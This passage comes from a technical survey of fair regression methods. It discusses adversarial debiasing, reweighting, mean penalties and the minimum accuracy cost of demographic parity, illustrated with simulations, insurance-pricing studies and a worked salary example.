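The paper prints a minus sign before the penalty, which would reward covariance instead of reducing it.

Sanford and colleagues tested both versions in a simulation based on 20,621 labelled locations in West Africa. They assigned forest cover at random, so the simulated roads had no real effect on it. A hidden variable, which could represent the slope of the land, made roads rarer and the satellite images greener. An ordinary model trained on 10,000 locations made roads appear to reduce forest cover, with a bias of about 0.025. Across 100 runs, the estimates from the adversarial models centred on zero, although the adversary had no access to the hidden variable.

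With few labelled locations, the adversarial estimates varied much more from run to run. A simpler correction, which measures the bias on labelled data and subtracts it from the coefficient, worked better in small samples. Sanford and colleagues calculated that researchers would need more than 2,500 labelled locations just to have an 80% chance of finding the bias statistically significant.

They then used real distances to the nearest road. The ordinary model exaggerated the relationship between roads and forest. A three-layer adversarial network recovered the value obtained from the true labels, and its estimate was more precise than the subtraction method's. Raising λ from 0 towards 1 quickly removed the bias. It also raised the MSE of a logistic regression but lowered that of a deep network, probably because the adversary reduced overfitting.

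### The blind spot of squared error

Replacing the linear adversary with a neural network removes some of its limits but not all of them. The lowest squared error comes from predicting the average attribute among people with the same prediction, E[A | f(X)]. A perfectly flexible adversary therefore has a loss of:

L_A = Var(A) − Var(E[A | f(X)])

Training against it penalises Var(E[A | f(X)]), which is DPVar with the prediction and the attribute swapped.

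For two groups coded 0 and 1, the average attribute among people with a given prediction is the share of them in group 1. If that share is the same at every prediction, the prediction and the group are independent, so the adversary enforces demographic parity. *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* points out that this argument fails for a continuous attribute, because the attribute's average can stay constant across predictions while the rest of its distribution changes.

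Suppose A has a standard normal distribution and the model predicts f(X) = A². People with a prediction of 4 are equally likely to have A = 2 or A = −2, so their average A is zero. The same holds at every other prediction. The best squared-error adversary, however large, therefore predicts zero for everyone and has a loss of 1, the variance of A. The model is perfectly fair by this measure, even though its average prediction is 0 for people with A = 0 and 4 for people with A = 2, and DPVar is 2.

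The insurer with U-shaped premiums described earlier has the same problem. The average age at every premium is 50, so a squared-error adversary can't do better than guessing 50 for every driver. Real premiums are rarely this symmetric, so the adversary would usually detect some of the pattern, but training would remove only that part.

The cause is the adversary's loss function, not the size of its network. In Zhang and colleagues' extension to continuous attributes, the adversary has to learn the whole distribution of A at each prediction. Using squared error amounts to assuming that this distribution is normal with constant spread. An adversary that also predicts the spread would detect the problem in the A² example, because the variance of A among people with a prediction of z is z. The adversary could also be trained to predict age bands instead of exact ages. In the insurance example,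 it would soon learn that a driver who pays 410 euros is middle-aged.

Several of these methods measure the highest correlation obtainable between the prediction and the attribute, but they differ in which of the two they can transform first. (DPVar fits the pattern once divided by the variance of the predictions.)

| Method | Transforms the prediction | Transforms the attribute | Detects a symmetric U-shape in the average | Detects a spread that grows with A |
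|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear adversary | no | no | no | no |
| Neural squared-error adversary | yes | no | no | yes |
| DPVar | no | yes | yes | no |
| HGR | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### An adversary that estimates HGR

Grari and colleagues use the two networks from their HGR estimate, u and v, as the adversary. The objective is:

minimise over f, maximise over u and v: MSE + λ · E[û(f(X)) · v̂(A)]

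The hats mark network outputs that the method standardises to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 within every batch. The average product is then a correlation, so the networks can't raise it just by producing larger numbers. Each round first updates u and v to raise the correlation, then updates the predictor to lower the whole objective. In the A² example, v can learn to square the attribute, which gives a correlation of 1 and exposes the dependence.

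Grari and colleagues also tried an adversary that estimates χ², the upper bound on HGR² that Mary and colleagues penalise. A single network, g, receives a prediction and an attribute together, and training compares real pairs with pairs whose attributes come from other people:

χ² = sup over g of E_real[g] − E_shuffled[g + g²/4]

This avoids having to choose a kernel for the density estimate, but the penalty can still be too severe when dependence is strong.

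Grari and colleagues tested their estimate of HGR on four curved relationships with zero linear correlation, simulating 500 pairs of values for each. Without noise, the networks recovered the correct value of 1 even for relationships that jumped or oscillated rapidly, where older approximations were too low. With noise, the networks gave the highest estimates, which the researchers interpreted as the closest to the truth. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because fitting the noise in 500 pairs would also raise the estimate.

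They also simulated household insurance in which the cost depends on the number of rooms, the floor area and the age of the building. Floor area is a curved function of the policyholder's age and has no linear correlation with it. An ordinary network's prices followed this curve. Training against the HGR adversary flattened the prices to around 226 euros at every age and raised the MSE by about 10%.

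Equalising residuals increased error much more in the same simulation. Reducing the residuals' HGR from 0.61 to about 0.3 raised the MSE by 67% with the HGR adversary, 80% with the χ² adversary and 98% with Mary and colleagues' method. These figures may overstate the increase needed. Because the cost depends on the policyholder's age only through floor area, a well-fitted model's errors should average zero at every age, but the ordinary network's errors also followed a curve with age. A better fit might have removed some of that disparity without raising the MSE.

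### A Wasserstein adversary

When there are only two groups, an adversary can compare their distributions directly. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is:

W = sup over s of |E[s(Z) | A = 1] − E[s(Z) | A = 0]|

Here the adversary is a function s that gives each person a score and whose slope can't exceed 1. If Z is the prediction itself, the Wasserstein distance W equals the average distance between matching quantiles of the two groups' predictions, so it reflects the size of a disparity in the prediction's own units. In the earlier example, where the model predicts 60,100 for every man and 60,000 for every woman, W is 100, while the KS distance is 1.

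*Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) applies the distance to the last hidden layer of a neural network instead of the prediction. If that layer has the same distribution in both groups, so does any prediction computed from it. The objective adds λ·W to the average of the two groups' errors. Averaging by group prevents a large group from dominating the error term. Zhao limits the slope of both the adversary and the final predictor by clipping their parameters to a fixed range.

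A small Wasserstein distance also limits the KS distance between the groups' predictions, but only loosely:

KS ≤ 2√(C · r · W)

In this bound, C is the highest density of the predictions and r is the steepest slope of the final predictor. If C is 5 and r is 1, guaranteeing a KS distance of at most 0.1 requires a Wasserstein distance of at most 0.0005.

Zhao tested the method on 1,823 law students, with gender as the sensitive attribute and undergraduate grades as the outcome. Training used 80% of the records, and the results are averages over five runs, with the variation between runs after the ± sign:

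| Weight λ | KS distance | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.296 ± 0.044 | 0.034 ± 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.222 ± 0.037 | 0.034 ± 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.116 ± 0.032 | 0.030 ± 0.000 |
| 5 | 0.084 ± 0.073 | 0.034 ± 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.048 ± 0.059 | 0.035 ± 0.001 |

The KS distance fell by 84% while the error barely changed. The difference between the two groups' errors also fell, from 0.011 to 0.006. Zhao suggests that the improved accuracy at λ = 1 came from the clipping, which can reduce overfitting.

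However, the result at λ = 10 looks too good. The test set has about 365 students, and if both groups' predictions came from the same distribution, the KS distance between them would still average about 0.09. The distance can be much lower if the model predicts almost the same grade for everyone, and it is zero if the prediction is constant. For example, three runs with a distance of 0 and two with 0.12 would give a mean of 0.048 and a standard deviation of 0.059. If this is what happened, a constant prediction is nearly as accurate as the ordinary network, and the experiment provides little evidence about how much accuracy parity sacrifices when a model has learned something useful.

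The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of λ, because Zhao raised the adversary's clipping limit from 0.1 to 10 along with it. The adversary has one hidden layer, so a limit 100 times higher allows scores up to 10,000 times larger. The fairness term could therefore grow by a factor of a million between the smallest and largest settings, rather than the factor of 100 due to λ alone.

The Wasserstein adversary compares pairs of groups, so it doesn't solve the problem with continuous attributes. *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* extends the idea by comparing the hidden layer's distribution at each attribute value to its overall distribution and averaging the distances. The method estimates the distribution at each value by giving more weight to people with similar values. It measures distance with a kernel, which gives the best adversary an explicit formula,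 so there is no second network to train. If the average distance is zero, any model built on the hidden layer has a GDP of zero.

### Adversaries in insurance pricing

Insurers often build prices in stages, which limits how much adversarial training can achieve in the final stage. As *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* describes, they may have over a hundred variables about a driver's neighbourhood and car. Separate models first compress these into a geographic score and a car score, and a final model combines the scores with information about the policyholder. If both scores correlate with gender and only the final model is trained against the adversary, it can do little except rely less on the scores, losing legitimate information along with the information about gender.

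The paper's solution is to train the two networks that produce the geographic and car scores together with the pricing model and the adversary, so the scores can change during training. On data from 100,000 French motor policies, this predicted claim frequency more accurately than the staged approach at every level of fairness.

The difference was largest for the total cost of claims. With a strong HGR adversary, the staged model's accuracy score, a deviance ratio, fell below −40, while the joint model's stayed close to or above zero. A negative ratio normally means a model predicts worse than a flat premium. Because a flat premium satisfies parity perfectly, the staged model's score reflects a failure of training rather than a loss of accuracy that fairness requires. The joint model's score suggests that it did little better than a flat premium.

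The same paper enforces separation for claim counts by training one HGR adversary for drivers with no claims, another for those with one claim and a third for those with two or more. These groups are 87.7%, 10.4% and 1.9% of the data. An adversary for demographic parity mostly reduced the disparity among drivers without claims, because they make up most of the data. The separate adversaries also reduced it among drivers with claims. Another experiment used longitude and latitude together as the sensitive attribute. In one area, the predicted probability of a claim fell from above 0.8 to between 0.4 and 0.6.

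*Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (Lim, Xu and Zhou, 2026) adapts adversarial training to products such as long-term care insurance. The price of such a policy depends on several rates, including how often healthy people become disabled and how often disabled people recover or die. One network summarises everything about a policyholder except age, and one adversary tries to predict race from the summary. A separate regression then predicts each rate from the summary and the policyholder's age. Sharing the adversary makes better use of the data than training a separate one for each rate.

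Leaving age out of the summary weakens the guarantee. If the summary is independent of race, so is the price at any fixed age, but average prices can still differ if racial groups buy policies at different ages. Lim and colleagues warn that achieving parity in practice often reduces accuracy by an unacceptable amount. They haven't tested the adversarial design. In their case study, which uses an American survey of people aged 50 and over, they adjust the predictions of an ordinary model instead.

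## The three methods on one worked example

The methods are easiest to compare on an artificial population, where short algebra gives every error and gap exactly, without sampling noise.

### The population

Half of the people belong to group A = +1 and half to group A = −1. Their outcome, Y, and the only other input, X, are:

Y = A + e, where e has variance 3
X = Y + A + u, where u has variance 1

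Both e and u are normally distributed with mean zero and are independent of each other and of A. Y could be a salary, in units of 10,000 euros above or below the overall average, and X a performance rating on the same scale. The groups' average salaries differ by 2 units. The rating is also biased, on average one unit too high in group +1 and one unit too low in group −1, so people with the same salary but from different groups have ratings 2 units apart on average.

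All averages are zero, so a linear model needs no constant and has the form f = βX + γA. A group-blind model has γ = 0. Since X = 2A + e + u, any choice of β and γ gives:

MSE = (1 − 2β − γ)² + 3(1 − β)² + β²
parity gap = 2(2β + γ)
same-outcome gap = 2(β + γ)

Both gaps are group +1 minus group −1. The first term of the MSE is the square of each group's average error, which is zero when the model gets both groups' averages right. The table follows from these three formulas once each method has chosen its weights:

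| Model | Weight on X | Weight on A | MSE | Parity gap | Same-outcome gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-aware, untreated | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Group-blind, untreated | 0.625 | none | 0.875 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Group-aware, reweighted | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Group-blind, reweighted | 0.667 | none | 0.889 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| Group-aware, half the parity gap removed | 0.75 | −1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
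| Group-aware, full mean penalty | 0.75 | −1.5 | 1.75 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Group-blind, full mean penalty | 0 | none | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |

### Dropping the attribute

The untreated group-aware model, 0.75X − 0.5A, can be rewritten as 0.75(X − A) + 0.25A, where X − A is the rating with its bias removed. The 0.25A term moves each prediction towards the group's average, which improves accuracy because the corrected rating is still noisy. This term causes the entire same-outcome gap of 0.5.

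Without A, the model can't correct the rating's bias. It can only trust the rating less, so the weight on X falls to 0.625, and the MSE and both gaps get worse. The new weight agrees with a standard formula for omitted variables that Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, applies to discrimination:

blind weight = 0.75 + (−0.5) · Cov(X, A)/Var(X) = 0.75 − 0.5 · 2/8 = 0.625

The error rises equally in both groups by symmetry, so nobody gains from the omission. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) gives a starker example from lending, where the same signal marks good borrowers in one group and bad borrowers in the other. A bank that doesn't know which group a borrower belongs to finds lending too risky, which leaves both groups and the bank worse off.

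Whether dropping the attribute harms fairness depends here on the size of the rating's bias. Let X = Y + cA + u, so that c = 1 is the example above. The group-aware model corrects for any bias, so its two gaps are 2.0 and 0.5 whatever c is. The group-blind model has larger gaps only if c exceeds 1/3. With an unbiased rating (c = 0), dropping A gives an MSE of 0.80, a parity gap of 1.6 and no same-outcome gap, the same as in the group-aware reweighted row. This is the case described earlier, in which reweighting does no more than delete the attribute.

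Žliobaitė instead recommends fitting the model with A and then replacing A's contribution with a constant. This resembles the benchmark that averages gender out of the German insurance premiums. In Žliobaitė's invented example, immigrants earn 500 less than natives with the same education, and they tend to have less education. A model that omits ethnicity estimates that each year of education adds 128 to earnings, when it actually adds 100. The recommended procedure gives the correct value of 100.

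On this population, the same procedure gives 0.75X, with an MSE of 1.0, a parity gap of 3.0 and a same-outcome gap of 1.5. All three measures are worse than when A is left out. Removing the weight on ethnicity makes sense in Žliobaitė's example because that weight represents discrimination in the salaries. Here the weight on A mostly corrects a biased rating, so removing it leaves that bias entirely uncorrected.

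### Reweighting

The reweighting rule simplifies for this population. For a member of group +1 with outcome y, the weight is:

w(+1, y) = ½ · (1 + exp(−2y/3))

In group +1, someone with an outcome of −3 gets a weight of ½(1 + e²) = 4.19, and someone with an outcome of 3 gets ½(1 + e⁻²) = 0.57. Group −1 has the same weights with the sign of the outcome reversed. Weights never fall below 0.5 but have no upper limit. About 1% of group +1 have outcomes below −3, and after weighting they account for nearly 7% of the group's total weight.

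The average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is (3 + e^(4/3))/4 = 1.698. In large samples, the effective sample size is therefore 1/1.698, or about 59%, of the actual one, so 10,000 records have an effective size of about 5,900. This calculation uses a limit that *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026) proves for a kind of survey weight.

In the weighted data, Y still has a variance of 4 but is no longer related to A. Group membership alone therefore doesn't help predict salary, and the model uses it only to correct the rating. The corrected rating is X − A = Y + u, and the best linear prediction of Y multiplies it by 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Unlike the untreated model, this model doesn't pull predictions towards the group average, and it gives the rating a slightly larger coefficient.

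The result, 0.8(X − A), satisfies separation. It is also the most accurate linear model that does, since a same-outcome gap of zero requires γ = −β and the MSE is then lowest at β = 0.8. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) derives a general formula for the best linear model under separation, using only variances and covariances. The formula's correction term, which links the inputs to the attribute, has the wrong sign for the paper's own constraint. Flipping the sign changes both weights, and the formula then gives the same model here.

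Enforcing separation raises MSE by only 0.05 but leaves most of the parity gap, which falls from 2.0 to 1.6. Because the groups' average salaries differ by 2.0, the model now underpredicts group +1 by 0.2 on average and overpredicts group −1 by the same amount. The untreated model had no average error in either group, so enforcing separation makes the predictions worse by the standard of equalised residuals.

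*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) measured the same effect in group-aware classifiers on simulated data with accurate outcomes. Where one group had more positive cases, reweighting a logistic regression cut the difference in positive predictions from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points and the difference in missed cases from 10.3 to 2.1. Part of the improvement came from missing more positive cases in the group that had more of them. When that group was a 20% minority, the percentage of its positive cases that were missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, which accounted for about three-quarters of the narrowing in missed cases. Overall accuracy barely changed, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed the increase in missed cases.

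The worked example is sensitive to group size in the same way. If group +1 made up 20% of the population, the reweighted model would underpredict its salaries by 0.34 on average and overpredict the majority's by only 0.09. Reweighting pulls predictions towards the overall average, and a small group is further from that average than a large one.

Reweighting widens both gaps for a group-blind model because it makes the model rely more on a biased rating. The slope of a one-input regression is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. The weights reduce the covariance from 5 to 4 and the variance from 8 to 6, so the slope rises from 0.625 to 0.667 and the gaps grow in proportion.

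This result differs from that of the earlier insurer, whose group-blind prices for powerful and small cars became equal after reweighting. The car was linked to cost only through the driver's sex, so removing that link left the model with nothing to use, whereas the rating here measures the salary directly. For a rating with bias c, reweighting widens both gaps of the group-blind model when c is between 0 and √3, and narrows them when c is larger. Ionescu and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to models without the attribute, and in the group-blind row they don't.

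### The mean penalty

A penalty on the squared parity gap changes only the weight on A in the group-aware model. Suppose the penalty lowers that weight by t, from −0.5 to −0.5 − t. Then:

MSE = 0.75 + t²
parity gap = 2 − 2t
same-outcome gap = 0.5 − 2t

With a penalty weight of λ, the best t is 4λ/(1 + 4λ), so λ = 0.25 removes half of the gap and no finite λ removes all of it. Removing the first half of the gap raises the MSE by 0.25, and removing the second half raises it by another 0.75, because the increase grows with the square of the shift. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020) prove in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression* that this pattern holds for group-aware models in general.

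Full parity reverses the same-outcome gap and makes it three times as large. Among people with a salary 2 units above average, the fully penalised model predicts 0.75 for members of group +1 and 2.25 for members of group −1. The mean penalty removes both the real difference in salaries and the bias in the rating, so group +1 gets lower predictions than equally paid people in group −1. This may be the intended result if the recorded salaries themselves reflect discrimination, but if they are sound, the penalty has replaced one disparity with a larger one.

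As λ rises, the same-outcome gap passes through zero before the model reaches parity. At that point, t = 0.25 (λ = 1/12), the model is 0.75(X − A), the MSE is 0.8125 and the parity gap is 1.5. A light mean penalty thus achieves separation almost as accurately as reweighting, with a slightly smaller parity gap. But the penalty doesn't identify this weight, so the developer would have to monitor the same-outcome gap while raising λ and stop when the gap reaches zero.

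A group-blind model has no weight on A to adjust, so the penalty can only shrink the weight on X. Both gaps shrink in proportion to that weight, and the same-outcome gap is always half the parity gap, so it never reverses. However, the model loses much more accuracy than the group-aware model. Reducing the parity gap to 1.0 requires a weight of 0.25 on X and raises the MSE to 2.0, twice that of the group-aware model with the same parity gap. Closing the gap completely requires a weight of zero, so the model predicts the overall average for everyone and its MSE is 4, the full variance of the salaries.

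### Adversaries with different inputs

The adversary's effect in this example depends on its inputs. Suppose it detects any remaining dependence, training continues until there is none, and the predictor is otherwise as accurate as possible.

If the adversary's only input is the prediction, that input follows a normal distribution in each group, with the same spread but centred on (2β + γ) in one and −(2β + γ) in the other. The groups are indistinguishable only if the centres coincide, which requires γ = −2β. The most accurate model that meets this condition is 0.75X − 1.5A, which is also the model that the full mean penalty approaches. The weight on A is negative, as it was in the simulation by Zhang and colleagues.

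The condition changes if the adversary also receives the true outcome. Among people with the same salary, the prediction depends on the group through (β + γ)A, so it gives the adversary no extra information about the group only if γ = −β. The best model is then 0.8(X − A), the same as with reweighting. Reweighting reaches this model without testing for separation, because A's only remaining use in the weighted data is to correct the rating, while the adversary enforces separation directly.

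For a linear predictor in this population, a linear adversary for separation is enough to give γ = −β.

For a group-blind predictor, γ is zero, so β must also be zero to meet the condition set by an adversary that receives the outcome. This adversary therefore forces a constant prediction, with an MSE of 4. Reweighting leaves the model nearly as accurate as before but makes it more unfair.

A third adversary, which receives only the prediction error, doesn't change the group-aware model, because the untreated model's error, 0.25e − 0.75u, already doesn't involve A. A group-blind model's error is independent of A only at β = 0.5, where the MSE is 1.0, the parity gap is 2.0 and the same-outcome gap is 1.0. This adversary is the only treatment of the group-blind model in the example that narrows both gaps and still leaves a useful prediction at full strength.

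Only a constant linear model can satisfy the first two adversaries at once, because γ can't equal both −2β and −β unless both coefficients are zero. The *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* says that, in general, parity and separation can't both hold if the outcome depends on the attribute and the prediction depends on the outcome. This is true for yes/no outcomes but not always for numerical ones. In this population, the prediction |X − A|, the absolute value of the corrected rating, satisfies both criteria and depends on the salary. It is useless as a prediction, though, because high and low salaries are equally common at every value of it.

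### What changes outside the example

**Linearity** matters most for the group-blind rows. A flexible group-blind model can use the rating to estimate the group, and the average of A among people with rating X is tanh(X/2). The most accurate flexible model is 0.75X − 0.5·tanh(X/2). Its MSE is 0.862 and its parity gap is 2.45, only slightly better than the linear model's 0.875 and 2.5. Reweighting still makes both worse, raising the MSE to 0.886 and the parity gap to 2.66.

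Flexibility does allow a group-blind model to reach mean parity without predicting a constant. The best such model is approximately:

f(X) = 0.75X − 2.73 · tanh(X/2)

The MSE improves only slightly, from 4 to 3.59, and some predictions have the wrong sign. People with a rating of 2 earn 1.12 units above the average, but the model predicts −0.58 for them. For people with a rating of −2, both figures have the opposite sign. In the middle of the range, a better rating lowers the predicted salary because it makes a person more likely to belong to group +1.

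Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, prove that something similar happens under full demographic parity with two groups. The best group-blind model relies on an estimate of the attribute it isn't given, and it doesn't always rank people by their expected outcomes. *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity* (2020) constructs a large family of group-blind predictions that satisfy parity. It singles out one that also equalises the groups' errors, but argues that this prediction is unsuitable for real use. In the salary example, any prediction based on |X| satisfies parity, because the size of the rating has the same distribution in both groups, but it does no better than a constant.

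Allowing nonlinear models would barely change the group-aware rows. For the untreated and full-parity models, no nonlinear version would do better. According to *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017), the most accurate model under separation is linear when the inputs, attribute and outcome are jointly normal. Here A takes only two values, so a nonlinear model can do better, but using a fully flexible model with reweighting lowers the MSE only from 0.8000 to 0.7997.

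The linear group-blind model cannot both use the rating and satisfy demographic parity because it has only one input. Suppose we add a second rating, V = Y − A + v, with its own independent noise of variance 1, which favours group −1 by as much as X favours group +1. V has the same average in both groups, so a group-blind model that uses V alone satisfies demographic parity with an MSE of 1.75, as accurate as the group-aware model with X. The average of the two ratings has no bias, and a model based on it satisfies separation with an MSE of 0.44. Real data sets usually have many inputs with different biases, so the penalty will often increase a group-blind model's error by much less than the table suggests.

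Equalising averages was enough for full demographic parity because the groups had equal spreads. If the rating's noise had a variance of 3 in group −1 and stayed at 1 in group +1, a model with a separate slope for each group would give the rating less weight in group −1. Under mean parity, its predictions would have a standard deviation of 1.5 in group +1 and 1.22 in group −1. A cut-off of 3 would then select 2.3% of group +1 and 0.7% of group −1, despite a parity gap of zero. An adversary could still use extreme predictions to detect the group, so adversarial training would no longer end at the mean-penalty solution.

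Unequal noise also breaks the equivalence between reweighting and the adversary that sees outcomes, because weights can't correct for inputs that describe one group less precisely. With a separate line for each group, the reweighted model would multiply the corrected rating by 0.8 in group +1 and by 0.57 in group −1. Group +1's predictions would then be 0.69 higher than group −1's among people with a salary 3 units above average, and 0.69 lower among those 3 units below. These differences cancel when averaged over all salaries, so the same-outcome gap would still be zero.

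## The accuracy that any fair regression must give up

When a fairer model predicts less accurately, part of the loss comes from the fairness criterion and the rest from how the developer meets it. In the worked example, the linear group-blind model with a full mean penalty has an MSE of 4.0, 3.25 above that of the untreated group-aware model. Mean parity requires only 1.0 of this increase, because a group-aware model can reach it with an MSE of 1.75. Withholding the group attribute adds 1.84, and restricting the model to a straight line adds the remaining 0.41.

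### The minimum cost of demographic parity

Let f*(x, a) = E[Y | X = x, A = a] be the most accurate group-aware prediction. Any other prediction g has:

MSE(g) = MSE(f*) + E[(f*(X, A) − g(X, A))²]

The accuracy that g gives up is therefore its average squared distance from f*. Two teams independently worked out how small this distance can be under demographic parity: Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, and Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*. Their answer is:

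least extra MSE = min over ν of Σₐ pₐ · W₂²(νₐ, ν)

Here pₐ is group a's share of the population, νₐ is the distribution of f* in that group, and ν is the common distribution that every group ends up with. W₂² is the average squared difference between matching quantiles of two distributions:

W₂²(ν₁, ν₀) = ∫₀¹ (Q₁(t) − Q₀(t))² dt

Qₐ(t) is the value that a share t of group a's predictions fall below. The best choice of ν is the barycentre, whose quantiles are the weighted averages of the groups' quantiles.

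A fair model has to turn each νₐ into the same ν. Of all the ways to pair the values of two distributions, pairing them by rank gives the smallest average squared difference, so no fair model can cost less than the formula. The following model costs exactly that much:

g*(x, a) = Σ_b p_b · Q_b(Fₐ(f*(x, a)))

Fₐ converts a prediction into a rank within group a. If a woman's predicted salary is at the 80th percentile among women, her fair prediction is the weighted average of the 80th-percentile predicted salaries for women and men. Everyone keeps their rank within their own group. The result requires each group's predictions to have a density, which rules out ties.

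Chzhen and colleagues also ask what this would cost an employer. They compare two people with the same rank, one from each group, and find that their combined pay rises if the larger group is better paid. But this comparison gives the smaller group too much weight. Total pay across the whole workforce doesn't change, because g* has the same overall average as f*.

For two groups, one of which has a share p, the minimum simplifies to p(1 − p) · W₂²(ν₁, ν₀). If the predictions are normal with means m₁ and m₀ and standard deviations s₁ and s₀, the quantiles are Qₐ(t) = mₐ + sₐ · z(t), where z(t) is the standard normal quantile. Since z averages 0 and its square averages 1, the cross term disappears from the integral. With groups of equal size:

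least extra MSE = ¼ · [(m₁ − m₀)² + (s₁ − s₀)²]

The first term is the increase in error required for mean parity, which a group-aware model can reach by shifting all predictions for a group by the same amount. The second is the further increase required for full parity. Suppose the groups' average predictions differ by 2 and their standard deviations are 1 and 2. Mean parity then raises the error by 1, and full parity raises it by 1.25 in total. Under mean parity alone, a cut-off 3 units above the average would select 0.1% of one group and 6.7% of the other. Under full parity, both groups have a standard deviation of 1.5, and the same cut-off selects 2.3% of each.

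Le Gouic and colleagues prove their formula for any criterion that depends only on each group's distribution of predictions. Mean parity is one such criterion, and it requires a minimum accuracy loss of V, the DPVar of f*. If the developer only requires DPVar to stay below some limit α, the minimum loss is (√V − √α)². Separation and equalised residuals also depend on the outcomes, so this result doesn't give their minimum loss.

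### A bound for group-blind models

Le Gouic and colleagues also show that the formula is a lower bound for any class of models, including group-blind ones. A group-blind model usually can't reach it, because the adjustment depends on A. Zhao therefore derived a separate bound for group-blind models that satisfy demographic parity:

e₀ + e₁ ≥ W(Y₀, Y₁)

Here e₀ and e₁ are the mean absolute errors in the two groups, and W is the Wasserstein distance between the groups' outcomes. The same inequality holds with root mean squared errors and W₂.

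The proof uses the triangle inequality. The distance W between group 0's outcomes and group 1's outcomes is at most the sum of three distances: from group 0's outcomes to its predictions, from those predictions to group 1's predictions, and from group 1's predictions to its outcomes. The first is at most e₀, because W uses the pairing of outcomes with predictions that minimizes the error, while e₀ uses the pairing of each outcome with the same person's prediction. The third is at most e₁ for the same reason. Under parity the second is zero, so e₀ + e₁ is at least the distance between the two groups' outcomes.

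The bound sets a minimum for the sum of the two groups' errors but doesn't determine how that sum is divided between them. Suppose a minority makes up 5% of the population and earns 10,000 euros less on average, with salaries otherwise distributed in the same way. A fair model could predict the majority's salaries perfectly and be wrong by 10,000 euros on average for the minority, yet its overall mean absolute error would be only 500 euros. Minimising the overall MSE divides the error almost as unevenly, since g* shifts perfect predictions by 9,500 euros for the minority and 500 euros for the majority. If the developer gives both groups equal weight in the loss, as Zhao recommends, the predictions for both shift by 5,000 euros.

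The bound is a weak guide to how much accuracy a model loses by not using A. Its proof doesn't assume that the model lacks A, so the bound also holds for models that use it. In the worked example, the bound guarantees an MSE of at least 1, but parity requires at least 1.75 with A and 3.59 without it. Zhao's extension to noisy outcomes subtracts twice the groups' unavoidable errors, which makes the bound negative in this example.

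Zhao also concludes that, without noise, parity adds less error to a group-blind model than to a group-aware one. The argument compares a lower bound for the group-blind model with the exact value for the group-aware one, so it doesn't prove the conclusion. The worked example is a counterexample once the random noise in the rating is removed. Parity then raises the MSE from 0 to 1 for a group-aware model, and from 0.36 to at least 3.2 for a group-blind one.

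### Post-processing as a floor

Chzhen and colleagues use the formula for g* to adjust any trained model. They estimate each group's distribution of predictions, then replace each prediction with the weighted average of the groups' quantiles at its rank, adding a tiny amount of random noise to break ties. The adjustment needs no recorded outcomes, so an insurer could estimate it from people who have only asked for a quote. For any underlying model, the expected KS distance between two groups is at most 6/√(n + 1), where n is the number of people from the smaller group in the data used for the estimate. Guaranteeing an expected distance of at most 0.1 therefore takes about 3,600 people from that group.

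The adjustment requires each person's group at prediction time, so European insurers can't use it to price by sex. An insurer may still be able to calculate the minimum loss of accuracy, which requires the attribute only in the evaluation data. To do so, it would train an ordinary group-aware model, sort the predictions within each group, average the squared differences between matching quantiles, and multiply by p(1 − p).

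That number is a floor for judging penalties, reweighting and adversaries. A method that removes only part of the disparity needs a lower floor. Because the cost grows with the square of the shift, removing half the disparity should cost a quarter as much. In the worked example, the methods compare with their floors as follows:

| Method | Parity gap left | Extra MSE | Floor for that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
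| Reweighting, group-aware | 1.6 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mean penalty, group-aware | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mean penalty, linear group-blind | 1.0 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Adversary that sees only the prediction, group-aware | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Only the group-blind model is far above its floor. A developer who sees such a gap in real data should check whether it comes from withholding the attribute, an overly rigid model or failed training, since only the last two have a technical fix.

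The estimated minimum loss of accuracy is only as reliable as the ordinary model used to calculate it. If that model predicts nearly the same number for everyone, parity will appear to require no loss of accuracy, which may be what happened in Zhao's law school experiment.

Estimating g* from limited data adds an error of its own, which belongs to the method and not to the criterion. Fukuchi (2025), in *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing*, measures this error as the average squared distance from g*. The main theorem covers algorithms that approach parity as the data grow. None of them can have a lower worst-case error than the best ordinary regression has within a single group, and a post-processing algorithm achieves:

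error ≤ C · (L² · R + T)

R is the worst-case error of the best ordinary regression, averaged over the groups. T is the error in estimating the adjustment, L limits how steep the adjustment can be, and C is a constant. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the adjustment stretches the first group's predictions by a factor of 1.5, which multiplies their squared errors by 2.25.

R usually matters more than T. Suppose the outcome depends on five inputs and both the regression function and the adjustment have two derivatives. Then R shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/9) and T to n^(−4/5), so ten times as much data divides R by 2.8 and T by 6.3. (Fukuchi prints half this exponent for R, which doesn't match the squared error in the theorem.) A developer who is allowed to use the attribute can therefore focus on predicting the outcome well and adjust for parity afterwards. The theorem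 doesn't show that post-processing beats a well-designed penalty on a particular data set, and Fukuchi reports no experiments.

### Other losses

The barycentre formula is specific to squared error. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*, show that for many other losses the best prediction under parity still has the form:

g(x, a) = Q(Fₐ(f*(x, a)))

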